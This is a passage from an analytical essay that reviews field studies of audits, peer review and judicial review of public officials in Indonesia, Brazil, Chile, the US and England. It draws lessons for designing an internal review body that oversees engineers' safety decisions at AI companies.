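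About 27.7% of the money was missing in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so the true reduction could plausibly be between zero and 17 points. Including smaller works such as drains and retaining walls gives a reduction of 9.1 points, with a range of about 1 to 18. One version of the calculation for roads alone gives a reduction of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The audits very probably reduced theft, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

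Most of this seems to have happened because officials expected the auditors, which makes it a fairly pure case of anticipated review. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. The auditors had visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, to show that the threat was real, but Olken found no significant difference between those villages and villages still waiting for an audit.

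However, these officials were certain that auditors would come, so the trial doesn't show what a 1% or 10% chance would have done. The theory gives no reason to expect the effect to shrink in proportion to the probability of an audit.

Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The usual penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, though a village could also lose future projects. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing money fell to about 6% in those villages. Publicity alone might have a weaker effect in a company, since an engineer has less to lose from a critical review read by colleagues than a politician does from one heard by voters.

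Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing, perhaps because the auditors could rarely prove theft. They found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most findings concerned procedure, such as a missing receipt or an unwritten tender.

In villages that scored one standard deviation higher on the auditors' administrative checklist, the share of money missing was 5.5 percentage points lower. The auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road did not predict missing money. This is mildly encouraging for a review body that works mostly from records, since poor records may point to poor decisions even when they don't prove a fault.

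The auditors did not check whom the officials had hired. Where an audit was coming, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since about 30% of all households surveyed had somebody in a paid job on the project.

Olken cautiously interprets the results as displacement, with officials replacing theft with favouritism. Another possible explanation is that officials worried about an audit hired relatives because they trusted them to work properly. But villagers with many social connections, whom officials should also find easy to trust, gained no similar advantage, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

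**Oversight by villagers.** Olken also tested a form of complaint-led review. In some villages, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. In others, it also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. Missing money fell by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

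The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but did not reduce missing materials. Villagers seem to have known more about the materials than the wages, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the difference. Olken thinks incentives mattered more. A worker can recover missing wages by complaining, but no individual loses much when a road has too little gravel.

Chatbot users may behave similarly. A user has a personal reason to object when a filter blocks their legitimate question. If the filter becomes slightly too loose, it spreads the added risk over many people, few of whom would complain even if they knew.

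### A temporary increase in audit risk in Brazil

Brazil's federal audit agency has long used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. In May 2009 it put 120 municipalities in a special group and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This gave them a 25% annual chance of an audit, compared with about 5% elsewhere. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011), a working paper revised until 2018, reports what happened to three kinds of local activity.

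| Activity | Problem measured | Level at normal audit risk | Change at higher risk (95% interval) | Worst likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 points (−25 to −5) | Prison, fines and loss of job |
| Health services | Households visited less than once a month by a health worker | 50% | About 0 (−21 to +21) | Loss of job |
| Cash transfers to poor families | Payment wrong for the household's income | 14% | About 0 (−6 to +7) | Loss of the benefit |

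The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing also fell by about 10 percentage points from 18% (95% interval 4 to 17 points). The same rise in audit risk did not detectably improve health services or cash transfers in the same towns over the same period.

Litschig and Zamboni attribute the difference to the penalties and to whether an audit can produce proof. Purchasing officials must document each step, so auditors can show that a tender was fake. If patients say a clinic was closed, its staff can deny it, and an auditor who arrives months later can't tell who is right. Fraud in the cash transfer programme was already uncommon, perhaps because neighbours and programme managers can easily see how many children a family has.

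This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately. The letter announcing the higher risk went only to mayors, so health workers may not have known about it. The interval for health visits is also so wide that the trial could have missed a 20-point improvement.

If the explanation is right, raising the review rate at an AI company would mainly improve decisions where a reviewer can prove a fault, such as a missing test run. It might not improve judgments about whether an answer sounds too flattering.

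In the purchasing study, unlike the Indonesian trial, the auditors themselves measured the outcome, so the apparent reduction in corruption could mean that officials who expected an audit hid it better. Litschig and Zamboni reply that irregularities that are hard to conceal also fell, such as using a procedure with restricted competition for a purchase too large to qualify for it.

Litschig and Zamboni also looked for signs that corruption had moved elsewhere. The auditors covered federal transfers, so an official could have stolen state money instead or waited until the period of higher risk had passed. The towns at higher risk did not receive noticeably different transfers, move spending between sectors or buy different kinds of goods. This makes large-scale displacement less likely, but Litschig and Zamboni can't rule it out because they had no audits of other funds or later years.

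Officials can also avoid an audit by doing less. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, finds that Brazilian mayors facing a higher chance of audit requested less money for infrastructure. Total transfers could still be unchanged, since infrastructure is only one part of them. Similarly, a team in a company might abandon a useful change because it could attract a reviewer. The reviewer would see fewer faults, but users would not get the improvement.

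The extra audits probably saved far more than they cost. Litschig and Zamboni put the cost of 24 more audits at $1.2 million, with about ten auditors spending two weeks on each. They estimate that the higher risk of being audited reduced the amount involved in corruption by about $60 million. Even if officials would have wasted or stolen only a tenth of that amount, the saving would be five times the cost.

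Audit risk rose by 20 percentage points in Brazil and by 96 in Indonesia, yet the effect in Brazil was at least as large. The two results are not directly comparable, because the Brazilian trial counted suspicious purchases while the Indonesian trial measured missing gravel and wages, and Brazilian officials faced harsher penalties. At most, the comparison suggests that a body may not need to review everything to change behaviour. Even so, the 25% audit risk in Brazil was much higher than the 1% that a small body might manage across a whole company.

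### What mayors learned from earlier audits

The special group in 2009 was a short experiment within a much longer one. Between 2003 and early 2015, Brazil's lotteries led to 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so auditors visited some places more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time.

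Municipalities that had been audited and those that hadn't faced the same chance of a future audit, so a mayor who knew the odds would have had no reason to be more honest just because of a past audit. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors didn't know the odds and revised their guesses after seeing an audit.

When auditors in Brazil visited one more neighbouring municipality, corruption fell by 7.5% in places with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about the audit. News of another mayor's audit seems to have influenced mayors almost as much as being audited themselves. This is probably the most relevant of the Indonesian and Brazilian results for a small review body, because people responded to a review of someone else's decisions. A body that shared its findings only with the team concerned would lose this effect.

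A past audit could reduce corruption in several ways. Voters might remove a corrupt mayor, or a mayor might behave better to win re-election or to avoid prosecution and damage to his reputation. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of these effects to the data. In the model, the threat of legal punishment explains 72% of the reduction. A past audit also raised the likelihood of legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%.

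They then used the model to simulate stronger enforcement. Raising the chance of an audit by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Raising legal costs by a tenth would reduce corruption by 9.8%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how mayors think, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between municipalities.

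The audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, as distinct from corruption. This is a serious problem for applying the results to AI companies, where an engineer who misconfigures a test environment usually gains nothing from it.

Litschig and Zamboni count as corruption some misconduct that lies between theft and incompetence, such as splitting a large purchase into small ones to avoid holding an auction. An official might do this to favour a friend or because an auction takes a lot of work. Splitting a purchase to avoid the work is quite similar to skipping an evaluation to save three days, and their main result suggests that the prospect of an audit can reduce this kind of misconduct.

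### How audits discouraged auctions in Chile

Audits can also push people towards a worse way of making a decision. Public bodies in Chile buy many goods either through open auctions, where any qualified firm can bid, or through direct contracts, where the buyer picks a supplier after getting one quote or sometimes three. In the years before 2011, the government encouraged auctions because they are more transparent and competitive.

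The national audit agency, the Comptroller, chose which bodies to audit in 2011 and 2012 partly by a secret score for their size and importance. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compares bodies just above the score's cut-offs, which auditors visited more often, with similar bodies just below. The auditors examined old contracts, so the researchers could study how the same bodies made new purchases during the audit year.

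Audited bodies used auctions much less and direct contracts more. Buyers justified over half of the additional direct contracts as emergencies, the excuse the Comptroller considered most open to abuse. Fewer suppliers competed, and more contracts went to firms that were small, local or already selling to the same body. Prices also seem to have risen, though the evidence covers only some products.

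These results surprised the Comptroller's leadership, who had expected audits to encourage auctions if they had any effect. To find out why, the agency carried out extra audits of 105 contracts in 2015 and recorded every check. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, had twice as many detected infractions, and were twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation. The auditors' protocol included 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions, but only four to seven for direct contracts.

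A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a careful buyer makes a small mistake in 3% of the steps that auditors check. If an auction involves 50 checks, she has a 78% chance of at least one adverse finding. With five checks on a direct contract, the chance is 14%. She can therefore avoid most of the risk by switching procedures, without becoming any more careful. (The error rate is hypothetical.)

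Professional embarrassment can evidently change what staff do even without severe penalties, although in Chile it made purchases less competitive. Gerardino and colleagues surveyed 213 purchasing officers, 27% of those they contacted. Formal legal penalties were fairly rare, but officers worried about their careers, what others thought of them and how they saw themselves. Among those who answered, 73% considered the overall consequences of an infraction at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. Officers typically had to explain infractions to their superiors, which officials described in interviews as painful.

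Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Officers might have taken advantage of an expected break from audits, but the records show that a second audit was no less likely, and most officers knew this. The audit might also have created so much work that officers fell behind and faced real emergencies, but in the survey they described audits as minimally disruptive.

Chile is a better comparison for an AI company than Indonesia in one respect. It ranked as the 20th least corrupt of 176 countries at the time, so the results are less likely to come from officials hiding theft from auditors. Honest staff who dislike criticism also have a reason to choose the procedure with fewer checks.

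AI engineers may face a similar choice when they can send a change through the full process or label it urgent. The full process might give a reviewer 50 things to check, and the urgent route only five. If the review body checks only what is in the file, teams will learn that changes labelled urgent attract less criticism. Abolishing the urgent route would still be a mistake, because some changes are truly urgent, as OpenAI's Sunday-night repair of GPT‑4o was.

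Gerardino and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors could check a random sample of the steps in the longer procedure, so that both procedures get the same number of checks. They could examine the justification for the shorter one more closely, or visit bodies more often if they use it heavily. They could also reduce the penalty for minor slips in the longer procedure. This last remedy seems easy for a company to adopt, since a reviewer can agree not to treat a missing note in an otherwise thorough evaluation as an adverse finding.

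The Brazilian trial gives some support to checking the justification. Towns facing a higher audit risk made fewer purchases through restricted procedures, the opposite of what happened in Chile. Brazil's auditors treated an unduly restricted procedure as an irregularity in itself, so officials had a reason to fear using one. The auditors recorded this irregularity in about 8% of purchases, and split purchases about as often. However, the two countries differ in many other ways, and the Brazilian towns were responding to a possible audit while the Chilean bodies were responding to an actual one.

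### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals is part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its judges decide appeals from veterans who dispute the department's decisions on benefits. For nearly 15 years, starting in 2003, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions for quality review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

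The Board's programme is closer to in-house review at an AI company than the experiments in Indonesia, Brazil or Chile are. The reviewers belonged to the same organisation as the judges, who were professionals making many similar decisions, and the problem was error rather than theft. But a veteran who loses can appeal to a court, whereas few people affected by a filter setting can challenge it. The Board also reviewed drafts before they took effect, which made its programme a kind of prior approval, although the judge kept the final say.

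*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The Board of Veterans' Appeals chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed drafts should have been much like the rest in every other way. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won a reversal. The estimates are precise, so the study was large enough to detect a useful effect.

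The programme was meant both to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce reversals. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that these purposes conflicted and that the programme was probably ineffective by design. Each error the attorneys recorded could help a veteran, but it also lowered the Board's measured accuracy.

Suppose the Board wants to report 95% accuracy. The attorneys can then record errors in no more than five of every 100 drafts they review. If a court would reverse 30 of those decisions, the programme can prevent five reversals at most, even if judges correct every error they hear about. The Board can meet its target every year without becoming any better at satisfying the court. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

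*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, goes further. It argues, from internal documents and interviews with senior officials, that the Board used the programme to placate outside overseers, above all Congress, with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames had run the Board's quality review office, and the paper bases its proposals for reform on a pilot he designed there.

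An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by promising its directors that 95% of configuration changes will pass review. Its reviewers would then be under pressure to pass doubtful changes. The company could measure their work better by repeating some of their reviews to see how many faults they missed.

The study can't show whether the prospect of review made judges more careful. The Board picked drafts that judges had already written, and a judge presumably wrote each one without knowing whether the attorneys would see it, so every draft carried the same prospect of review. If that prospect made judges more careful, it improved the reviewed and unreviewed drafts equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

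The study therefore provides strong evidence about correction but almost none about deterrence. Measuring deterrence would have required reviewing some judges' cases at higher rates than others', as in the two-group test suggested earlier for AI teams. The data include cases from 2002, before the programme began, but too much else may have changed for a before-and-after comparison to settle the question.

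There are indirect reasons to doubt that review deterred judges much. A judge who signed, say, 500 decisions a year would have had 25 to 50 of them reviewed, so judges could hardly have thought review unlikely. But the immediate result of an adverse finding was a memorandum, which the judge could apparently disregard. The standard may also have been a problem, since the attorneys' objections would not necessarily have shown a judge what the court objected to.

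The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a later version of the programme. Its report *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) covers fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The Board still checked a random sample of drafts each month for certain types of error, which it defined itself. It had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate, and nobody checked the calculation. It had also lost data, so GAO could not verify the published rate for two of the four years.

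Over three of those years, the court sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board's judge had not explained the findings adequately. Veterans with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this rate can't be applied to all the Board's decisions. But it is high for an organisation with a long-running quality programme, and the Board had not fully analysed why so many decisions were sent back.

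GAO recommended that the Board monitor whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers had found. Under a procedure introduced in December 2024, a judge has ten days to say whether she will make the correction. The Board then calculates the share of judges who agree, which officials reported in 2025 was high. The procedure should make a memorandum harder to ignore. But the agreement rate is another measure that can be high while the court continues to send decisions back, particularly if reviewers raise only points that judges will readily accept.

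The Board rejected a recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. It argued that judges should be independent and that some variation is proper. GAO replied that it wanted evidence to guide training, not to force judges to agree. Engineers have no comparable claim to independence, so an AI company could give the same proposed change to several teams and see whether they reach the same decision.

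### Peer review among food inspectors

Daniel Ho, one of the researchers who studied the Board, also tested a more cooperative kind of review. His *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) reports a trial at the health department for Seattle and King County, which randomly assigned half of its food-safety inspectors to peer review for about four months. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant together, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed about 60% of the time.

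The inspectors in the trial also recorded about 17–19% more violations than the control group when they worked without a partner, and they seem to have become more consistent with one another. They may not have become more accurate, since an inspector can be too strict. But inspectors who had just argued about what the rules meant were probably catching at least some things they would previously have missed.

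Peer review changed decisions that nobody reviewed, an effect the Board's study could not test for. Deterrence probably doesn't explain the change, because the inspectors were mainly comparing judgments and had little to fear from a disagreement. They seem to have learned what the health code required. A company that wants fewer mistakes may gain more from having staff compare judgments than from threatening them with a review, especially since Brazil's audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement.

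It also takes much more staff time. Half the department's inspectors took part for months, whereas a small review body has only a few people. A company could start with one difficult class of decisions, such as filter thresholds for medical questions, and have pairs of engineers from different teams judge the same cases before comparing their answers. The review body could publish the disagreements and its view of each one, so other teams could learn from them.

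### Reviewers who will soon work with the person under review

Colleagues may be less reliable when they have to decide whether somebody was wrong. In England, High Court judges sometimes sit on Court of Appeal cases alongside judges who review High Court decisions. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Clare Leaver used the timing of these encounters in *Bias in Open Peer-Review* (2015) and found that reviewers were about 30 percentage points more likely to uphold a decision when they would soon be working with the judge who had made it.

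The timing was close to random, so better decisions by these judges are unlikely to explain the difference. The effect was stronger when the two judges held the same rank. Senior judges are experienced, have secure jobs and give public reasons for their decisions, yet the prospect of an awkward few days together seems to have influenced them. An engineer reviewing a colleague whose help she will need next month has less protection from that pressure.

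An effect this large could end deterrence. In the earlier example of 150 high-risk changes, the expected loss from skipping the tests was 3.2 days, just above the three days saved. If friendliness cut the chance that a reviewer would report a fault from 80% to 50%, the expected loss would fall to two days and every team would skip the tests. The English figure may not apply to engineers, but when a body reviews only a small share of changes, lenient reviewers can easily undo its deterrent effect.

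Government audit agencies take precautions to keep their auditors independent. Chile's Comptroller minimises contact between auditors and the staff they audit, and forbids socialising. Brazil's auditors work in teams of about ten, are paid by the federal government and visit towns that nobody could have predicted. A company's own review body can't copy all of this, since its members may socialise with the people they review. It could at least avoid assigning reviewers to teams they have recently worked with or are about to join.

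Excluding colleagues completely would often remove the only people who understand a particular filter or test environment. They could explain the technical details and discuss difficult cases, as the Seattle inspectors did, while someone who won't be working on the team later decides whether to make an adverse finding. Outsiders who stay long enough can become colleagues too, so METR might want to replace some of its staff at Anthropic occasionally.

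## Studies of how officials respond to administrative courts

Judges who review councils' decisions in England don't have to work alongside the officials they criticise, so they are probably less tempted to be lenient. But they hear very few cases and can rarely punish anyone. Platt and colleagues still concluded that a rise in court challenges may help English councils to improve. Their figures support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. In homelessness offices with long experience of the courts, officials kept making unlawful decisions. The best evidence that courts change decisions they don't review comes from a few judgments from which officials learned something new, and this learning is mostly a different effect from deterrence.

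### Court challenges and star ratings in 149 councils

Platt and colleagues counted the judicial review challenges against 149 of England's larger councils between 2002 and 2005. The average council faced about five a year. Some faced none, and one faced 103 in 2002. About two thirds of challenges end before a final ruling, according to an earlier paper by Platt and colleagues, so the average council probably received fewer than two final rulings a year.

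If such a council decided 10,000 applications a year, people would challenge 0.05% of its decisions. An official who weighed only the risk and cost of losing a case would ignore a chance that small. So if challenges improve a council's services, officials are probably responding to something else as well.

The researchers measured quality with a government assessment that gave each council between zero and four stars. Ratings were rising anyway over the period, with the share of councils with four stars growing from 14% to 26% and the number with none falling from 12 to one.

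The statistical model places each council on a continuous scale of quality, with cut-off points between star ratings. It adjusts for the year, the type of council, local deprivation, the number of law firms doing publicly funded work, and the size and make-up of the population. It also allows for lasting, unmeasured differences between councils, such as staff morale. These differences account for about 87% of the otherwise unexplained variation.

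The model gave two main results:

- Each challenge that a council faced in a year went with a score 0.0508 points lower (95% interval 0.029 to 0.072).
- Among councils with the same number of challenges, each one by which that number had risen went with a score 0.0316 points higher (95% interval 0.006 to 0.057).

Both figures are small. The three-star band is about 3.4 points wide, and the general improvement between 2002 and 2005 was about 1.5 points.

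The first result probably means that poor services attract challenges. Councils with more challenges also had more complaints to the local government ombudsman, and the number of nearby law firms made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for local population. Because English courts review the cases people bring, they therefore seem to deal more often with the worse councils.

Platt and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that an unusual number of challenges shocks a council into improving. But when a council's challenges rise, both figures apply to it. If the change is this year's number minus last year's, challenges contribute

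−0.0508 × this year + 0.0316 × (this year − last year)

to the score, which is the same as

−0.0192 × this year − 0.0316 × last year.

If a council that has always faced five challenges a year faces ten, its predicted score falls by about 0.10 points that year. If the number stays at ten, the score falls by another 0.16 points the year after.

The positive figure comes from comparing councils that now face the same number of challenges. If two councils both face ten, the one that faced only five last year is predicted to score better. That council may have learned something from the sudden rise, or it may just have a better recent record.

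Platt and colleagues' model predicts a worse rating after an increase in lawsuits, which weakens one of the paper's main arguments. They reason that if lawsuits harmed services by diverting staff, an increase could only make services worse, so the positive figure counts against that explanation. Their interpretation could still be right if the negative figure mostly reflects lasting differences between councils. But they report similar figures from a version of the model that compares each council with itself over time, which makes this defence harder to accept.

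They are cautious about cause and effect. They point out that nobody knows how long a council takes to change after a challenge, and that a third factor could raise both challenges and ratings. For example, a new chief executive might refuse more applications and also improve the council's management.

The star ratings are another weakness, because critics thought councils could manipulate them. The ratings also rewarded good procedures, so a council that reacted to lawsuits by tidying its paperwork might have gained a star without housing anyone better.

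The link between challenges and low ratings came mainly from education cases and, to a lesser extent, from housing cases that did not involve homelessness. The researchers warn that some types of case may have been too rare to show a pattern. Still, the study provides little evidence about homelessness decisions, the kind that scholars of judicial review have examined most closely.

### Why councils respond when courts can't punish them

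A council that loses a judicial review usually faces little beyond legal fees and lost staff time. The court typically declares what the law is and trusts the council to follow it. A claimant gets no compensation merely because a decision was unlawful, and English judges do not appoint monitors to check whether a council has complied.

Platt and colleagues conducted 42 interviews, mostly with council officers at different levels of management, to find out why councils respond. Many said they wanted to obey the law because it was right. "We were not sitting around worrying about judicial review", one told them. Lawyers were more likely to mention avoiding the next lawsuit. Some officials also worried about their council's reputation, and at least one council listed litigation among its corporate risks.

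Officials have an obvious reason to tell researchers that they respect the law, so some of their less flattering explanations may be more convincing. One said that "the council would rather have the court telling them they have to do it", because a judgment makes it easier to fund an unpopular service. An engineer who has wanted more time for safety tests could similarly use an adverse finding from a review body to get it. If so, review would help people inside the company who already agree with the reviewers, without frightening anyone.

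In the 2003 Hillingdon judgment, a court ruled that the London borough had misunderstood its duties to young people who had arrived as unaccompanied child asylum seekers and had been in its care. The borough had to keep supporting them until they were 21, or longer if they stayed in full-time education. Some staff welcomed the ruling because they now knew what to do. But Hillingdon and other councils thought central government provided too little money for this support.

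Many councils responded by moving young people into the correct legal category without significantly changing the help they received. A council lawyer said it would be "foolish" not to use the new category, because otherwise a local firm of solicitors "will be on to us". This is unusually direct evidence that officials anticipate review. But the councils mainly changed the category on the file, which a solicitor can check much more easily than the quality of a young person's care.

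A team at an AI company could respond in the same way to a finding that it had classified risky changes as minor. It might label all later changes correctly but test them no better than before.

**The Caerphilly judgment.** Two years later a judge criticised Caerphilly, a Welsh council, for failing a boy who had left a young offender institution. Staff said the boy had refused to cooperate. The judge replied that his refusal did not excuse them from trying, and that they must at least record in detail what they had done and failed to do, and why. He also spelled out what councils must do in such cases, so that others could use the judgment.

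The ruling shocked many councils and badly hurt morale in Caerphilly. Officials took a long time to find it helpful, but interviewees later said it had "a massive effect", especially on the plans councils write for young people leaving care. In 2006 councils in Wales held a major conference about how to comply. Those directly affected in Caerphilly became proud of what they had since achieved.

Councils that nobody had sued evidently changed their practice too. They can't have done so in anticipation of the judgment, because it came "out of the blue". The judgment gave them a detailed standard and an example of how harshly a judge might criticise them, and the interviews don't show which mattered more. A review body that publishes one detailed decision would also provide both. To learn which one works, it could publish the standard to all teams but the criticism to only some.

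Platt and colleagues think courts can change councils partly because lawsuits surprise them. A council can prepare for an audit, but not for a lawsuit about something it had never questioned. They expect less change where people routinely sue to obtain something scarce, such as housing, because officials there may treat each challenge as part of the job.

### Unlawful decisions in heavily litigated offices

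Homelessness officers had more experience of the courts than most officials. In *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law*, Halliday (2004) examined how direct experience of litigation affected later practice in three English homelessness offices. Unlawful decisions persisted despite that experience, which suggests that a high chance of review is not enough to make officials careful.

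Halliday's explanation is that courts can secure compliance only if several things are true of the officials, their workplace and the law. The main conditions are:

- officials know what the law requires, including what judges have said in earlier cases;
- they care about acting lawfully, which he calls legal conscientiousness;
- they are competent enough to apply a general principle to a new case;
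- other pressures, such as budgets and performance targets, do not outweigh the law;
- the courts can enforce their rulings strongly enough to matter.

Knowledge and enforcement are close to two of the four conditions for a deterrent effect given earlier, a predictable standard and consequences for an adverse finding, but conscientiousness and competence are not. An official who fears the court but misunderstands its ruling will make unlawful decisions, and so will one who understands the ruling but thinks the applicant doesn't deserve help. A credible threat might change the second official's behaviour but would do little to change the first's.

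Officials can find it hard to apply even a single word competently. Hunter and colleagues studied how housing officers decide who is "vulnerable" and found that simple rules are easier to know. They also argue that a rule should be "inoffensive" and "liveable". Officials are less likely to resist a rule if it doesn't offend their sense of fairness and they can work with it every day. An AI company could ask its engineers which of its rules they find pointless or impossible to follow in the time available, since those are probably the ones staff are most likely to evade.

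Officials sometimes know that they are in breach of the law, as a homelessness case shows. In 2014 Ms Imam, a wheelchair user with three children, applied to the London borough of Croydon for help. The council decided that it owed her housing, then gave her accommodation that it accepted was unsuitable. Courts have held that the duty to provide suitable housing is immediate, according to Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers, but she still had to ask a court to order the council to comply. Croydon knew the rule and had applied it to her correctly, so explaining the rule again would have achieved nothing.

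Judges do not always make allowances for a lack of resources. In a 2023 case against another London borough, Redbridge, the judge accepted that housing officials often work under significant pressure. Garden Court Chambers' *Homelessness update* (2024) quotes his conclusion that the council had still "fallen far short of what Parliament has ordained" and that the court could not relax its review because of that pressure.

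Barristers chose to write about these two lawsuits, so the cases illustrate Halliday's point about pressure but do not show how common such pressure is. The equivalent in an AI company would be a team that knows it should test a change to its network rules but does not have the staff to do so before the deadline. Criticism from a review body would help only if it persuaded a manager to provide the staff or move the deadline.

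The review article *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law by Simon Halliday* (2006) points out that Halliday also considers the difference between formal and substantive compliance, a distinction drawn by the legal scholar Julia Black. The councils that changed young asylum seekers' legal category but not their care complied only formally. A review body that checks whether a team has filled in a form will struggle to distinguish the two.

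### Where the two studies conflict

Halliday's findings are more compatible with those of Platt and colleagues than they first appear. He studied offices that had long faced many legal challenges. The larger study by Platt and colleagues also found that heavily challenged councils tended to be worse, but it attributed improvement to a rise in challenges, regardless of how many a council usually faced. An office could therefore be poor, face frequent challenges and still improve a little whenever the number rose.

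The two studies also measured different things. Halliday examined whether officials made homelessness decisions lawfully. The star ratings covered entire councils, including schools and social care, and gave little weight to the legal reasoning behind a refusal, so a council could gain a star while its homelessness office kept misapplying the law.

Neither study has the comparison needed to settle whether courts made officials more careful. Halliday had no similar offices that had never faced a lawsuit, so he can't tell how many unlawful decisions his three would have made without legal challenges. They might have made far more. The larger study compares councils that faced different numbers of challenges, but nobody assigned those numbers at random.

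The studies do seem to conflict over how much officials care about the law. Platt and colleagues contrast the strong wish to comply that their interviewees described with Halliday's findings. Part of the difference may be that they interviewed many managers and lawyers, while Halliday focused on the routine work of the people who decide applications. A manager may sincerely believe that the council obeys the law without knowing how staff handle applications. If that is the reason, a company that asks its team leaders whether staff take the review body seriously will get too favourable an answer.

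In their earlier paper, Platt and colleagues listed factors quite like Halliday's. They thought a council's response to an important judgment depended on its legal competence, capacity, culture and local circumstances. They also found that challenges had only a limited effect on services before judgment, but that judgments could have a much larger effect, including on other councils. Although the two groups disagree about officials' motives, they agree that the same ruling can have very different effects in different places.

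How well these findings apply to AI companies depends partly on the reviewer's authority. Council officials often regard obeying the law as part of their job, and a High Court judge represents the law. Engineers may feel no similar duty towards an internal committee, especially if they think its members know less about the model than they do. But a company can usually give a team more money or time than a government gives a homelessness office, so managers who want to remove competing pressures should find it easier to do so.

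### What happens after a court rejects a decision

When a court finds a decision unlawful, it normally sends it back to the same council or department to make again. Critics have long suspected that officials then reach the same decision with better reasons. Bondy, Platt and Sunkin (2015) tested this in *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* by analysing 502 judgments and collecting information from claimants' solicitors about what happened after 198 cases.

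They found that public bodies that had to reconsider a decision often changed it in the claimant's favour. Claimants most often benefited by getting or keeping a service, or by getting a decision that a body had failed to make. Solicitors often thought that even unsuccessful challenges had improved services or relations between the two sides.

Claimants' solicitors are a good source on whether their clients got a house, but they are less reliable on whether the council later treated other people better, because they see little of its routine work and have a reason to think their cases worthwhile. The Public Law Project, which published the report, is a charity that promotes access to these legal remedies. A survey of the officials on the losing side might have produced a less favourable picture.

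Many disputes end before a judge decides them. Councils often reconsider and settle in the claimant's favour. Platt and colleagues cite research by Robin Creyke and John McMillan as evidence of similar behaviour in Australia. A council that settles may have recognised its mistake, or it may only want to avoid legal costs. Either way, the claimant gets a better result, but someone with an identical case who doesn't bring a claim may get nothing.

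The effects on individual decisions are therefore fairly encouraging, but almost all of them are corrections of decisions that had been challenged. A review body that sends a prompt change back to the team responsible can reasonably hope that the team will properly reconsider it. To learn whether other teams have changed their practice too, the body would have to examine decisions that nobody challenged.

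One London borough tried to apply the lessons of its lawsuits to its other decisions. Partly because it faced so many legal challenges, it reorganised so that lawyers took part when officials first considered a case. The lawyers could notice problems early and teach front-line staff about the law. This seems to have reduced the number of lawsuits, perhaps because decisions improved and perhaps because refusals became harder to challenge in court.

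### Defensive decision-making

Critics of judicial review fear the second possibility, that officials will protect decisions from challenge instead of improving them. For example, an officer might copy a paragraph of approved reasons into every letter refusing housing to a homeless person. The letters would be more likely to survive in court, but the same people would be refused.

Written reasons can be useful even if officials write them only because they fear a lawsuit. The Caerphilly judge insisted on detailed records because without them nobody could tell what the council had done for the boy. Writing down a reason may also make an official notice that it is a bad one. A company could test whether review improves decisions or only the explanations for them by having assessors grade the decisions without seeing the explanations. If the explanations improve over time but the decisions don't,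 review is probably producing defensive paperwork.

American government provides some evidence that better analysis on paper need not lead to better decisions. Federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major new regulations, and a White House office reviews their work. *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (Coglianese, 2002) summarises research which found that costs exceeded benefits in about a quarter of the rules whose effects agencies had valued in money. Statistical studies had not shown that White House review made regulations noticeably more cost-effective. Agencies may have had good reasons for some of the rules whose costs exceeded their benefits, and the law sometimes forbids them to consider costs. Review may also have stopped the worst proposals.

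Lawsuits also take staff away from other work. A county council lawyer told Platt and colleagues that a threatened case about one young person could occupy two or three members of a team that would otherwise deal with child protection. Another official complained that while everyone concentrated on the case in court, "other things start to fall apart". The first lawsuit might then help to give the next person who complains a legitimate grievance.

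A review body could do similar damage by asking a small safety team to spend three weeks explaining one threshold. Limiting the time each review takes from the people under review seems at least as important as limiting the number of reviews. Councils had no such protection, since they could not control how many people sued or how complicated the cases were.

### Courts and the pace of American rulemaking

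A council that loses a homelessness case has to reconsider one family's case, whereas a court can strike down an American agency's regulation for an entire industry, which may have taken years to write. Agencies therefore have much more reason to worry about the courts while they write a rule. Many legal scholars believe that this worry has made agencies slow and timid, an effect they call "ossification".

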